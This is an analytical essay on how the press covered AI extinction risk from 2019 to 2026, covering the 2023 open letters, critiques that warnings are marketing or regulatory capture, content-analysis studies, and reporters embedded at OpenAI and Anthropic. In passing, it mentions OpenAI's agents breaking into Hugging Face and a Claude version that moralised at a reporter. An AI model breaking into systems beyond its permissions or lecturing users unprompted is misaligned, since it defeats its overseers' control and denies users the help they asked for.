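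Some of the signatures are open to question. Musk asked rivals to pause in March and was soon reported to be backing a competitor to ChatGPT. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to Musk's company xAI that same year. The March list also included fake names at first, among them China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Some genuine signatories did not believe in the extinction risk and wanted attention for other risks. The number of signatures on the pause letter is therefore a bad measure of how many experts feared human extinction. The May list is a better measure because its organisers confirmed each name and the statement is clearly about extinction.

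Besides signing, Hinton resigned from Google, giving notice in April. He had not signed the pause letter or another letter that spring from a scholarly society for AI, because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he worked there. In the 1980s he had also left Carnegie Mellon for Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. Leaving Google was not purely a sacrifice, though. He was 75 and had worked there part-time, and Brown, writing for MIT's business school, reports that he gave his age as one reason for leaving. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said. It also suggests that worried people who still work at a lab may say less in public than they think, so reporters who rely on current staff could understate the worry.

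The founding of the labs also suggests that the fear came before the products. Yudkowsky was working on the problem before any of the labs existed, and a 2016 quote that Weiss-Blatt uses against Altman supports the same point. In it, Altman says that his friends talk about how the world will end when they get drunk, that an AI attacking us is one of their favourite scenarios, and that he keeps guns, gold and gas masks. OpenAI was then a young nonprofit with nothing to sell. Altman may have learned later that the fear was useful, but he didn't invent it to promote ChatGPT.

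None of this shows that the danger is real, but it makes the simplest version of the marketing claim, that the whole thing is a stunt, very hard to defend.

### The harms already here

The March letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied on 31 March on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" and said the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, which they listed as the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

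"None" is too strong, because the signatories had asked whether to let machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and had called for watermarks, audits and liability for harm, some of which the four authors said they supported. The critics are right that exploited workers and stolen data are missing, and that the central demand would not have affected any product on sale. Mitchell also objected, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4".

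Their reply contains a better argument than the complaint about omissions. They wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" moves responsibility from the people who build a system to the system itself. If a chatbot defames someone, people who think of it as a mind may blame it instead of the company that chose to release it. The argument could hold even if people had unlimited attention for every kind of risk.

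Most versions of the distraction argument assume that attention is scarce. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists the neglected harms: wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice.

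Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the May statement on the day it appeared. Their reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, was careful, and neither alarmist nor dismissive. They granted that recent advances had perhaps made it more likely that some future AI would wipe out humanity, but they objected to the word "priority", which they thought should be reserved for the most important and urgent problems. They thought history suggested that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

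Whether extinction deserves priority depends on how probable it is and how soon people must act to prevent it, and neither side could establish these in 2023. That spring, critics asserted that talk of extinction distracts people from other harms, a claim researchers have since tested by experiment. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) later repeated the case for putting urgent harms first, and based it partly on researchers' limited resources, which are easier to verify than a limit on the public's concern.

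### Rules that suit the incumbents

On the day of the May statement, Alex Kantrowitz tweeted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times reminded readers that Facebook had used a similar method, asking for rules and then getting a say in writing them. The center's money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, which weakens the idea that the labs were behind the statement, though they could still benefit from it. By November, Kantrowitz (2023), in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, argued that the warnings might be sincere but that others were exploiting them, which helped big companies and hurt open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use.

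Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Suppose a law requires every developer of a powerful model to pay for $10 million of safety audits a year. OpenAI expected about $1 billion in revenue for 2024, so the audits would cost it 1% of sales. A start-up with $10 million in the bank would have to close, and a group that gives its model away would have no sales to cover the audits. The law might still be good, but the biggest company would have a reason to like it that is unrelated to safety.

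OpenAI's public statements fit this theory fairly well. The pause letter quoted the company's own view that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied that the point was now. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models and take licences away from companies that broke the rules. He added that the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects. Someone trying to crush them would ask for the opposite, though Altman gave up nothing by saying this.

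OpenAI's lobbying fits the theory less well. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had privately urged European officials in 2022 to soften the draft AI Act. Under earlier drafts, general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 might have counted as "high-risk", which would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the broader wording.

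In Brussels, OpenAI wanted lighter rules for a product it was already selling, whereas a company seeking regulatory capture would want heavy rules that only it could afford. Across the two capitals, it favored strict rules for models nobody had built yet and lenient ones for models already bringing in money. The distraction critics would have predicted this, but a company that sincerely believed GPT-3 was harmless and its successors dangerous would do the same, so the lobbying record can't establish OpenAI's motive.

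The pattern ended when OpenAI became less keen on rules for future models as well. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, arguing that the federal government should handle such matters. In Techdirt's *2024*, Weiss-Blatt treats the bill as a cautionary tale about panic. After winning amendments, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again and said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

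By early 2026, Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that backs political candidates who favour AI safeguards, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading personal donor to a political committee that fights state-level AI laws. If the warnings of 2023 were a joint plan by the established labs to get rules that suited them, the labs no longer agreed on what those rules should be.

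## What newspapers printed: the content analyses

The 2023 arguments over AI coverage relied mostly on examples. A critic of the press could cite a frightening or sneering headline as typical of how the media covered AI, but one headline can't show how common such stories are. Content analyses measure that by counting them.

### How the counting works

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, asked whether The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal had hyped AI. They searched a news database for articles in the three newspapers with AI as a main subject, and kept those that mentioned it in the title or first paragraph. This left 208 articles, almost half of them from the Journal. They were published between July 2021 and June 2022, at least five months before ChatGPT was released.

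Three graduate students then coded each article on 40 points, including whether it mentioned benefits or costs of AI, which it gave more weight, whom it cited, and whether it was about the past, present or future. The instructions covered ambiguous cases. For example, a harm that might happen counted the same as one that had happened, unless the article said it was unlikely.

Such rules are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, allows for the fact that coders will sometimes agree by luck:

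alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two coders sort 100 articles into "mostly benefits" and "mostly costs" and differ on 10, when guessing would have made them differ on 50, alpha is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1 and guesswork gives about 0. The students practised together before the test, and their scores were generally above 0.80, which is high. A high alpha means that the coders understood a rule alike, but they can do so even if the rule measures the wrong thing.

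Vicsek and colleagues counted coverage as hype only if media attention was rising and the language was exalted, with talk of revolutions and breakthroughs or comparisons with the discovery of fire. They included only hopeful exaggeration. They acknowledged that other scholars write of "doomsday hype", but thought leaving it out made little difference in a year when few articles mentioned doom.

### Three American dailies before ChatGPT

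Most of the 208 articles contained neither hype nor "disappointment rhetoric", the researchers' term for complaints that AI has fallen short of expectations. Disappointment was more common than hype. The Times ran a long article on how little had come of the grand plans for Watson, IBM's once-famous AI system. Hype usually took up only a sentence or two, next to a quote from someone in the industry with a stake in the product.

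The attention test was inconclusive. AI coverage in the three papers began rising steadily around 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023. Attention in the year under study was low compared with 2019 but high compared with 2012. The researchers could still conclude that AI was not in a hype phase, because the language had already not met the test for hype.

Although the coverage was cautious, benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. That lead comes from the Journal, where 58% of articles leaned towards benefits and 27% towards costs. The Post leaned towards costs, by 50% to 29%, and so did the Times, by 43% to 38%. If each paper counted equally, benefits and costs would be almost level, at about 42% and 40%.

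The drawbacks reporters wrote about were mostly mundane. Just over half of the articles mentioned something AI did badly, a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, and a fifth mentioned surveillance or privacy. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses. Nine percent were counted in a category for unforeseen risks and runaway technology, but only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and the writers who used them were usually complaining about them.

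Some of this caution came from guest writers rather than reporters. One of the sharpest attacks on hype in the sample was a Post article by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the four researchers who would answer the pause letter a year later. The gloomiest line quoted in the study, that humans might have "spawned something we cannot govern", also comes from a Post opinion piece. The findings therefore describe what these papers printed, which is not quite the same as how their reporters wrote.

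### Before and after ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To cover the news that most people see, they left out paywalled papers and used 18 of the most visited free English-language sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. They report an average of 132 articles a month before the release and 842 after, a little over a sixfold increase, though the abstract gives the increase in attention as tenfold.

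There was too much text to code by hand, so the researchers used software to parse the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and identify their semantic frames. In linguistics, these are types of situation with standard roles, and they are unrelated to the frame an editor chooses for a story. For example, the word "warning" indicates a situation with a speaker and a topic. The researchers listed the situations that involve danger, such as warnings, thefts, weapons and killings, and counted how often each one appeared.

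The share of articles with at least one such danger term rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Longer discussions could explain some of that rise, since the average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before ChatGPT and 11.8 times after, giving alarming words more chances to appear. But danger terms also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of everything the software tagged, which longer discussions wouldn't explain.

Two readers then coded 400 of the danger sentences, 200 from each period. About a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT presented AI as the source of the danger, and nearly as many presented it as the remedy. Afterwards, about two-thirds presented it as the source. The readers agreed on roughly four sentences in five, so the exact figures are uncertain, but each separately found the same large shift.

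The share of the word "warning" and related words tripled, which Ryazanov and colleagues take as a sign of more caution and perhaps alarmism. But the second six months they studied include the pause letter, Yudkowsky's essay in Time and Hinton's departure from Google. "Scientist warns" is an accurate headline when a famous scientist has warned of something, so the count can't separate reporters who became more alarmed from reporters who quoted alarmed people.

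Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, analysed 1,682 headlines from the same twelve months, taken from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries. They set out to measure "AI anxiety", the unease that comes from presenting AI as a kind of alien beyond human control. They chose this over sorting headlines into positive and negative because they thought a cheerful story could mislead as badly as a gloomy one.

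Their index combines nine features of a headline. A headline scores higher if AI is the subject of the sentence, if the verb is one normally used for people, if it contains question marks, pronouns or words about the future, and if it mentions a dark theme such as an uprising of machines. Naming a real person, place or organisation lowers the score. The researchers used principal component analysis, which reduces a set of overlapping measurements to a few combinations that capture most of the variation, and added the results to produce a score from 0 to 10.

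After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 10.59% overall, falling by 6.82% in the national papers and rising by 61.41% in the regional ones. The researchers suggest that papers that had followed AI for years stayed calm, while those that rushed into the subject were less equipped to cover it well.

The regional figure is less reliable than it looks. Going by the growth rates in the study, La Voz de Galicia, which had the lowest anxiety score of the ten newspapers, supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT and about a third afterwards. The regional average would have risen even if no newspaper had changed its tone, because the others' share of the headlines grew. Some of the others also started from very few headlines. Output at the Münchner Merkur rose more than 37-fold, so its earlier score can only rest on a handful. Sanguinetti and Palomo accept that the small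 numbers at some regional newspapers may have distorted the results.

It is also unclear how well the index measures anxiety. The headline "Can ChatGPT plan your wedding?" could easily score higher than "Hinton warns of human extinction", because it has a question mark, a pronoun, AI as the subject, a human verb and no named person. The Hinton headline has a dark theme but a named human subject and no question. The researchers also ran ordinary sentiment software, which found that positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after ChatGPT's release, though the gap narrowed.

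The British press looked gloomier to Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, an early snapshot of 671 headlines from January to May 2023. They read the headlines, let themes emerge, and assigned each headline to one:

| Theme | Share of headlines |
|---|---|
| Impending danger | 37% |
| Explanation or information | 26% |
| Positive capabilities | 13% |
| Negative capabilities | 11% |
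| Experiments by reporters | 4% |
| Humour | 4% |
| Unclassified | 5% |

The 37% of headlines classed as "impending danger" seem to cover any large threat to society, not only extinction, since the examples include both Elon Musk warning of "annihilation" and a Daily Mail headline about robots putting a quarter of jobs at risk. Roe and Perkins describe coverage as swinging between promise and danger, but more than a quarter of the headlines explained a product or an update, such as a new chatbot in Snapchat. They found few differences between left-leaning and right-leaning papers.

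All three studies end on 30 or 31 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May, so the studies include coverage of the pause letter but almost none of the coverage of that statement.

João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen compared AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. Writers in all three papers commonly likened AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Magalhães and Smit nevertheless rejected the idea that journalists had systematically hyped AI. They found a recurring assumption that AI's impact is unavoidable, though its course is unknown. The University of Manchester summarises the results in *Less hype, more drama*.

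Magalhães still holds journalists responsible. He says they served the interests of the big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to people who want to resist it. Stories can treat AI as inevitable without using superlatives, so the hype test on the three American dailies would miss such stories. But the university's summary describes themes without counting them, so it is difficult to say how much of the coverage did this.

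### How often extinction comes up

The largest count covers 27 countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, pick out those that reported a negative impact of AI, and it found 16,312. It then sorted the impacts into categories. An article could fall into several, and the model handled six of the categories well enough to use:

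| Risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, lost creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, instructions for weapons) | 8.29% |
| Existential | 7.24% |
| Environmental | 1.86% |

That puts existential risk fifth out of six, with about 1,180 articles, or around 2.8% of the initial 42,853. Besides extinction, the category includes loss of control over AI leading to war and AI acting against human interests.

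The 7.24% figure for existential risk is approximate because the model made mistakes. When the researchers checked it against 1,060 impacts they had coded by hand, it had put 14.6% into a plainly wrong category. They kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples people had found. The true share for existential risk could easily be a percentage point or two higher or lower, but it is very unlikely to be as high as the share for jobs or privacy.

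Existential risk's share was largest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9% in each, and smallest in Africa. Outlets on the right mentioned it somewhat more often than outlets on the left (9.1% against 6.8%).

A companion paper shows how much such rankings depend on the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the same news database and years for six countries, but a different list of risks. "Socioeconomic and environmental" risks were the most common, although environmental risks came last in the 27-country study. The second list groups them with jobs and inequality. Among American outlets, those on the right wrote most about misuse by criminals and other malicious actors, and those on the left wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm.

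The before-and-after study found a similar pattern on free news sites. About 1.9% of AI articles mentioned artificial general intelligence both before and after ChatGPT, but because total coverage had grown so much, the number of such articles rose from 15 in the first six months to 100 in the second. Someone who read only AI news would have met the idea as rarely as before, while someone who read the news in general would have met it nearly seven times as often. Complaints that extinction was suddenly everywhere can therefore be right even though its share of AI coverage barely moved.

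Extinction is more visible among the danger sentences that the two readers coded by hand. Depending on the reader, it came up in 21 or 23 of the 200 sentences from before ChatGPT and in 33 or 35 of the 200 from after. But fraud, cheating, job losses and vague talk of danger grew faster. Existential risk made up about a third of the sentences in which AI was the source of danger before ChatGPT, and about a quarter afterwards. The samples are too small to prove that this share fell, but they show no sign that extinction was crowding out other dangers. Critics feared it would, and the coding can't fully test that fear because it had no separate category for discrimination or the exploitation of workers.

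These counts measure how often extinction comes up, not whether a story took the danger seriously or scoffed at it. To test the complaint that coverage swings between alarm and dismissal, a researcher would have to sort the 1,180 or so articles on the subject by attitude. The counts do show that those articles were a small share of AI news in these years, most of which was about products, jobs, privacy and fraud.

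A small share of articles can still have a lot of influence. These methods count a front-page story and a paragraph on page 20 equally, and they don't measure how many people read either. Counting articles would give the Guardian's widely read piece on worst-case scenarios the same weight as its less popular companion piece.

### Whom reporters quote

In the three American dailies, 155 of the 208 articles cited someone who worked for a company. Researchers and other experts outside companies appeared in 134, politicians and officials in 35, former company employees in 32, and activists in eight. This fits Rasmus Nielsen's judgement, from his survey of earlier research, that industry leads the coverage.

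Tone went along with the choice of source:

| People the article cites | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product (52 articles) | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others (115 articles) | 46% | 32% |
| No invested people, or nobody at all (41 articles) | 12% | 71% |

"Invested" sources here include university scientists talking about systems from their own labs, as well as salespeople. Vicsek and colleagues found that these scientists were also noticeably positive about what they were building. The usual sorting of sources into companies and independent experts hides this.

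A vendor's quotes probably make some articles friendlier, but the subject of a story also determines its sources and its tone. A reporter covering a new voice feature for Amazon's Alexa will call Amazon and describe what the feature does, and quoting an activist as well wouldn't turn the story into an investigation. A reporter investigating wrongful arrests will call the people who were arrested.

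The 21% in the first row are articles in which everyone quoted had a stake in the product and the journalist supplied the criticism, which suggests that reporters don't have to follow their sources. At the Times, 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake leaned towards costs, compared with 7% at the Journal. These percentages come from only 52 articles across three papers, but they suggest that coverage depends on the newsroom as well as the sources.

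News coverage of AI has long relied on a small group of experts and reporters. Ryazanov and colleagues describe an earlier study, by J. Scott Brennen and others, of 30 years of American and British news. The ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the space given to such experts. Only 6% of the experts were women, and reporters favoured industry researchers over university researchers. Another study, of four American and British outlets over 11 years, found that one reporter, Cade Metz, who later broke the news of Hinton's resignation, had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles.

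After ChatGPT's release, quotes and job titles such as "CEO" and "president" became more common in sentences about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues infer that company heads and political leaders gained a larger role, which they think worsened an old imbalance. But they didn't check who was being quoted, and some of the increase came from reporters quoting chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The link between company sources and good news may have ended in 2023, when three lab heads signed the statement on extinction. Before then, a reporter who called a company mostly heard about benefits. Afterwards, the reporter could hear about both benefits and possible catastrophe in one interview. A study that codes sources only by employer can't show whether the alarm in an article came from a critic of the industry or from its most prominent executives, and the claim that warnings are marketing depends on that distinction.

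### Why some studies find hype and others caution

| Study | Sample | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 full articles, three US dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | Little hype, more disappointment |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Sentences from 5,846 articles, 18 free news sites | June 2022 to May 2023 | Danger more prominent after ChatGPT |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | 1,682 headlines, ten newspapers, five countries | June 2022 to May 2023 | Anxiety up in regional papers, down in national ones |
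| Roe and Perkins | 671 UK headlines | January to May 2023 | Danger the largest theme |
| Allaham and colleagues | 42,853 articles, 27 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | Existential risk fifth of six risks |

The timing explains much of the sober tone in the three American dailies. The articles date from a lull between the 2019 peak and the arrival of ChatGPT. They reliably show how the papers covered AI then, but they are poor evidence about 2023, when total coverage in the same papers rose sharply.

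The Journal and the Post, which compete for some of the same readers, leaned in opposite directions in the same year. The free sites in the 18-outlet study include tabloids and aggregators that hardly covered AI until late 2022. Only about 1% of Fox News's articles in that sample came from before ChatGPT. People may also blame newspapers for the mood of social media. Sanguinetti and Palomo mention a Latin American survey in which 42% of digital news coverage was optimistic about AI and 13% was pessimistic, compared with 23% and 31% on social media.

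Editors write headlines to attract clicks, so a calm article can have a frightening headline. But the two headline studies reached different results. Danger was the largest theme in the British study, while positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in the five-country study, even though both samples include The Guardian and the Manchester Evening News. In the British study, two researchers read each headline and decided what it was about. The five-country study mostly used software that scores the emotion in a headline's words. Such software can struggle with a headline about using AI to detect breast cancer in poor women, which mentions disease and poverty but is probably good news.

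Definitions of hype differ too, which matters most when the subject is extinction. The two-part test for the American dailies doesn't count fearful exaggeration as hype, while other definitions do. *AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a special issue, describes hype as built into journalism's norms, its working conditions and the industry's rhetoric. On that view, a plain report of a product launch can be part of the hype, even though counting adjectives would not detect it.

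Researchers have cited the same study for opposite complaints about AI coverage. In 2018 Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard published a study of British coverage for the Reuters Institute. Vicsek and colleagues cite it for the criticism that business dominates the news and plays down the risks. Roe and Perkins cite it for the argument that the British press dwells on sensational threats to the world. Both complaints could be true of different articles.

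Academic publishing is also slow. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, compare English and Spanish news about big data and AI only up to 2024. The newest article in the 27-country study dates from October 2024, nearly two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Extinction took up a small share of coverage in these samples, but that may not hold for 2026.

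## Reporters inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Most reporters who cover AI work from outside the labs. Since 2019 a handful have spent days, weeks or months inside OpenAI or Anthropic with the lab's consent. Employees told them things that aren't in press releases, such as how likely they think it is that a rogue AI will destroy humanity.

### How the reporters got in

Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review went to OpenAI in August 2019, while the company was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. She spent three days in the office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees and outside experts. Her profile, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), came out the following February. Hao later wrote in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that OpenAI had warned staff not to talk to her outside approved interviews and had given a security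 guard her photograph in case she turned up uninvited.

Anthropic approached Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, in 2023. A few months earlier, he had written about Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling him to leave his wife. *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (Roose, 2023) describes how he did several weeks of interviews, sat in on product meetings, and used Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 shortly before its launch.

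Steven Levy of Wired has profiled both OpenAI and Anthropic. For *What OpenAI Really Wants* (Levy, 2023), he rode through London in a van with Sam Altman and talked to researchers in the office café. The newsletter cncentrate interviewed Levy about the story and mentioned that he had known Altman for some time and that OpenAI would be on Wired's October cover. For his 2025 profile of Anthropic, Levy sat in on meetings and interviewed Dario Amodei several times.

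In November 2025, CBS's "60 Minutes" broadcast Anderson Cooper's visit to Anthropic. CBS News' trailer, *Anthropic*, advertised a look inside the company's "well-guarded" headquarters. The following February, Texas Public Radio (2026) introduced Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker as a journalist who had spent months inside Anthropic, trying to work out what Claude can do and how well its makers understand it.

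| Account | What the company opened | What the story emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Hao on OpenAI, 2020 | Three days in the office | Openness giving way to secrecy and competition |
| Roose on Anthropic, 2023 | Weeks of interviews, product meetings, early use of Claude 2 | Builders who fear their own product |
| Levy on OpenAI, 2023 | Time with Altman on the road and with staff in the office | A fanatical pursuit of AGI |
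| Levy on Anthropic, 2025 | Staff meetings, several interviews with Amodei | Among other things, Claude as a sort of fellow employee |
| "60 Minutes" on Anthropic, 2025 | Headquarters, the chief executive and some of his staff | A company warning about its own technology |
| Lewis-Kraus on Anthropic, 2026 | Months inside | Whether the builders understand what they have built |

Levy has discussed the terms of his access more openly than most reporters. He told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) in 2025 that a reputation for fair stories helps him get access, and that he always tells a company what direction his story is taking. When Microsoft invited him in for a story about its recovery, it did not control the text. He also asked for interviews about complaints of anticompetitive behaviour, and he printed things that Microsoft would not have chosen.

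Levy also remembers when reporters didn't have to negotiate access. In 1984 he phoned Microsoft to say he was coming, and ended up in Bill Gates's office with no press officer in the room. Now even the head of a four-person start-up may have a publicist who wants to sit in. Mark Zuckerberg, whom Levy once interviewed at home, has found that he can talk to friendly podcasters instead of reporters. Levy thinks the AI companies still want their stories told because they are involved in something "pretty scary", but they could change their minds, as Zuckerberg did.

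### What they made of it

Hao found that OpenAI's employees voted every year, mostly for fun, on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them expected it within 15 years. She wrote that competition and the need for money had eroded the company's founding ideals, and that it was "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image, and retaining the loyalty of its employees". Many of her sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation or had no permission to speak. Within days, The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reported her findings.

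By the time Levy visited, ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and his Wired profile opened with mobs of admirers in London. Levy described the staff as fanatical about building AGI and making it safe for humanity, but added in brackets that the researchers seemed more excited about building it than about making it safe. Hao's whole article had been about a similar gap between mission and practice. Levy didn't hide this gap, but he gave it only one sentence, so someone reading quickly would come away from the two profiles with very different opinions of the company.

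Roose expected Anthropic to show him a cheerful future of chatbot tutors and new cures, but he found its people "more interested in scaring me". One employee had trouble sleeping because of AI. Another put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within ten years at 20%. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told Roose that nobody had planned the gloom, and that many people arrived sceptical of the long-term dangers but changed their minds when they saw how quickly the systems were improving.

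These confessions don't settle whether insiders warn about AI in order to sell it, because the employees were talking to a columnist their employer had invited. Roose mentioned the suspicion himself, and the print headline in the Times seems to play on it: "Existential Dread? It Comes Standard With the Product." His more telling report was that Anthropic had built a version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and never released it because employees feared that people would misuse it. If so, Anthropic's fear led it to give up a chance to launch first, which would have been worth far more than a newspaper profile. But the account came from Anthropic, and sceptics can reply that nobody knew in mid-2022 how popular chatbots would become.

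Roose was clearer about the effects of Anthropic's concern for safety. It had improved the company's image and its standing in Washington, where Jack Clark was briefing members of Congress and Amodei had gone to the White House. It had also produced a jumpy chatbot that lectured Roose on his morals when he tried to provoke it.

Some of the least flattering material in Roose's article came from sources outside the company. TechCrunch had obtained a fundraising document in which Anthropic sought as much as $5 billion for a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and rival companies were eager to gossip about Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. During his weeks inside Anthropic, Roose observed the mood and heard the reasons people gave for working there.

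Roose could not find out whether Claude was safe. Anthropic's main safety technique at the time, Constitutional AI, gave a model a written list of principles and used a second model to correct it when it broke them. Roose thought the idea was clever but admitted that he had "no clue" whether it worked. In his own trials, Claude seemed about as good as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, with slightly stronger guardrails.

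### Who got to answer back

Roose's main outside critic was Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford. Liang argued that a developer who really believes that language models could end humanity should stop building more advanced ones. Roose took this to Amodei, who had three replies:

- Researchers can't study the safety problems of the most advanced models without having such models.
- Some discoveries make a model both more capable and safer. A Claude that understands language better is also better at noticing when it is breaking its own rules.
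- If everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it.

Roose found the argument about conscience the least convincing, because it reminded him of the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. The argument also assumes that competition won't corrupt Anthropic's motives. The argument about research may justify building an advanced model, but it doesn't obviously justify selling one. Amodei answered that if Anthropic never released anything, the chatbots people used would not be the safe ones. That holds only if Anthropic's chatbots are safer than the others, which Roose couldn't check.

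Cooper's programme gave the critics much less room. The written version, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, attributes the charge that Amodei exaggerates the risks for business reasons to "some in Silicon Valley", without naming anyone. It quotes only people who work at Anthropic. When Cooper asked about the accusation of "safety theater", Amodei replied that people can verify some of the company's claims now, while others depend on the future. That was a reasonable answer, but the obvious next step was to ask an outsider which claims had been verified.

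In the American dailies of 2021 and 2022, stories that quoted only insiders were usually cheerful. CBS also quotes only insiders, but they talk about biological weapons, criminals who misuse Claude, and the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, as well as about curing cancer.

CBS also reported that about 300,000 businesses used Claude and brought in roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and observed that the warnings had not stopped the company from gaining customers. That is some evidence against the idea that fear drives buyers away. It is no evidence that fear attracts them, since a business might buy Claude because it writes good code. (CBS reported that Claude was helping to write 90% of Anthropic's own.)

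The most widely repeated remark seemed to go against Amodei's interest. He told Cooper that he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making the big decisions about AI. Rogelberg's *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (2025), in Fortune, made this its main point, and the magazine was still promoting the article three months after the broadcast. An executive who says he should have less power sounds sincere, and Amodei may well be, but the remark had no downside for him that week.

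### What it cost to write a harsh profile

Hao says OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after her profile came out. She writes in her book that Altman told the staff in an email that the article was clearly bad, though not catastrophic.

People outside OpenAI also argued about the profile. In *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists, one user quoted the AI researcher Rao Kambhampati, who said the profile had the tone of a hit piece without an actual hit. Another accused Hao of stabbing the company in the back and advised others not to trust her. A third said that very uncharitable writers should find people less willing to invite them in or tell them things.

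Others on the thread defended her. One thought that a company called OpenAI should expect complaints about secrecy, and that much of its publicity felt like hype. This commenter cited OpenAI's announcement of Microsoft's investment, which described building AGI without a word such as "attempt". Another suspected that an editor had sharpened the headline and the tone. None of these people spoke for OpenAI, but the thread is useful because people rarely state the threat that reporters worry about.

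That threat could change coverage even if no reporter writes any differently. Suppose a lab admits ten reporters one year, and five write harshly and five gently. The next year it invites back only the gentle five. Every inside story that year will be gentle, and a researcher who compared the two years might wrongly conclude that access had made the reporters gentler. The pool of candidates is also small. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a forum post by an employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains reporters, gives a colleague's estimate from around the start of 2025 that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time. A press office can easily read what all 20 have written before inviting any of them.

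The main difficulty in comparing the profiles is knowing why one is kinder than another. Roose came to find Anthropic's anxiety reassuring, and ended by wondering whether technology companies could use a little more doomerism. His weeks inside the company may have won him over. Or his recent unpleasant experience with a rival's chatbot may have already inclined him to like a nervous company, and Anthropic may have guessed this. Or Anthropic in 2023 may have deserved a kinder article than OpenAI did in 2019. The profiles are too few, and differ too much in writer, company and year, to separate these explanations.

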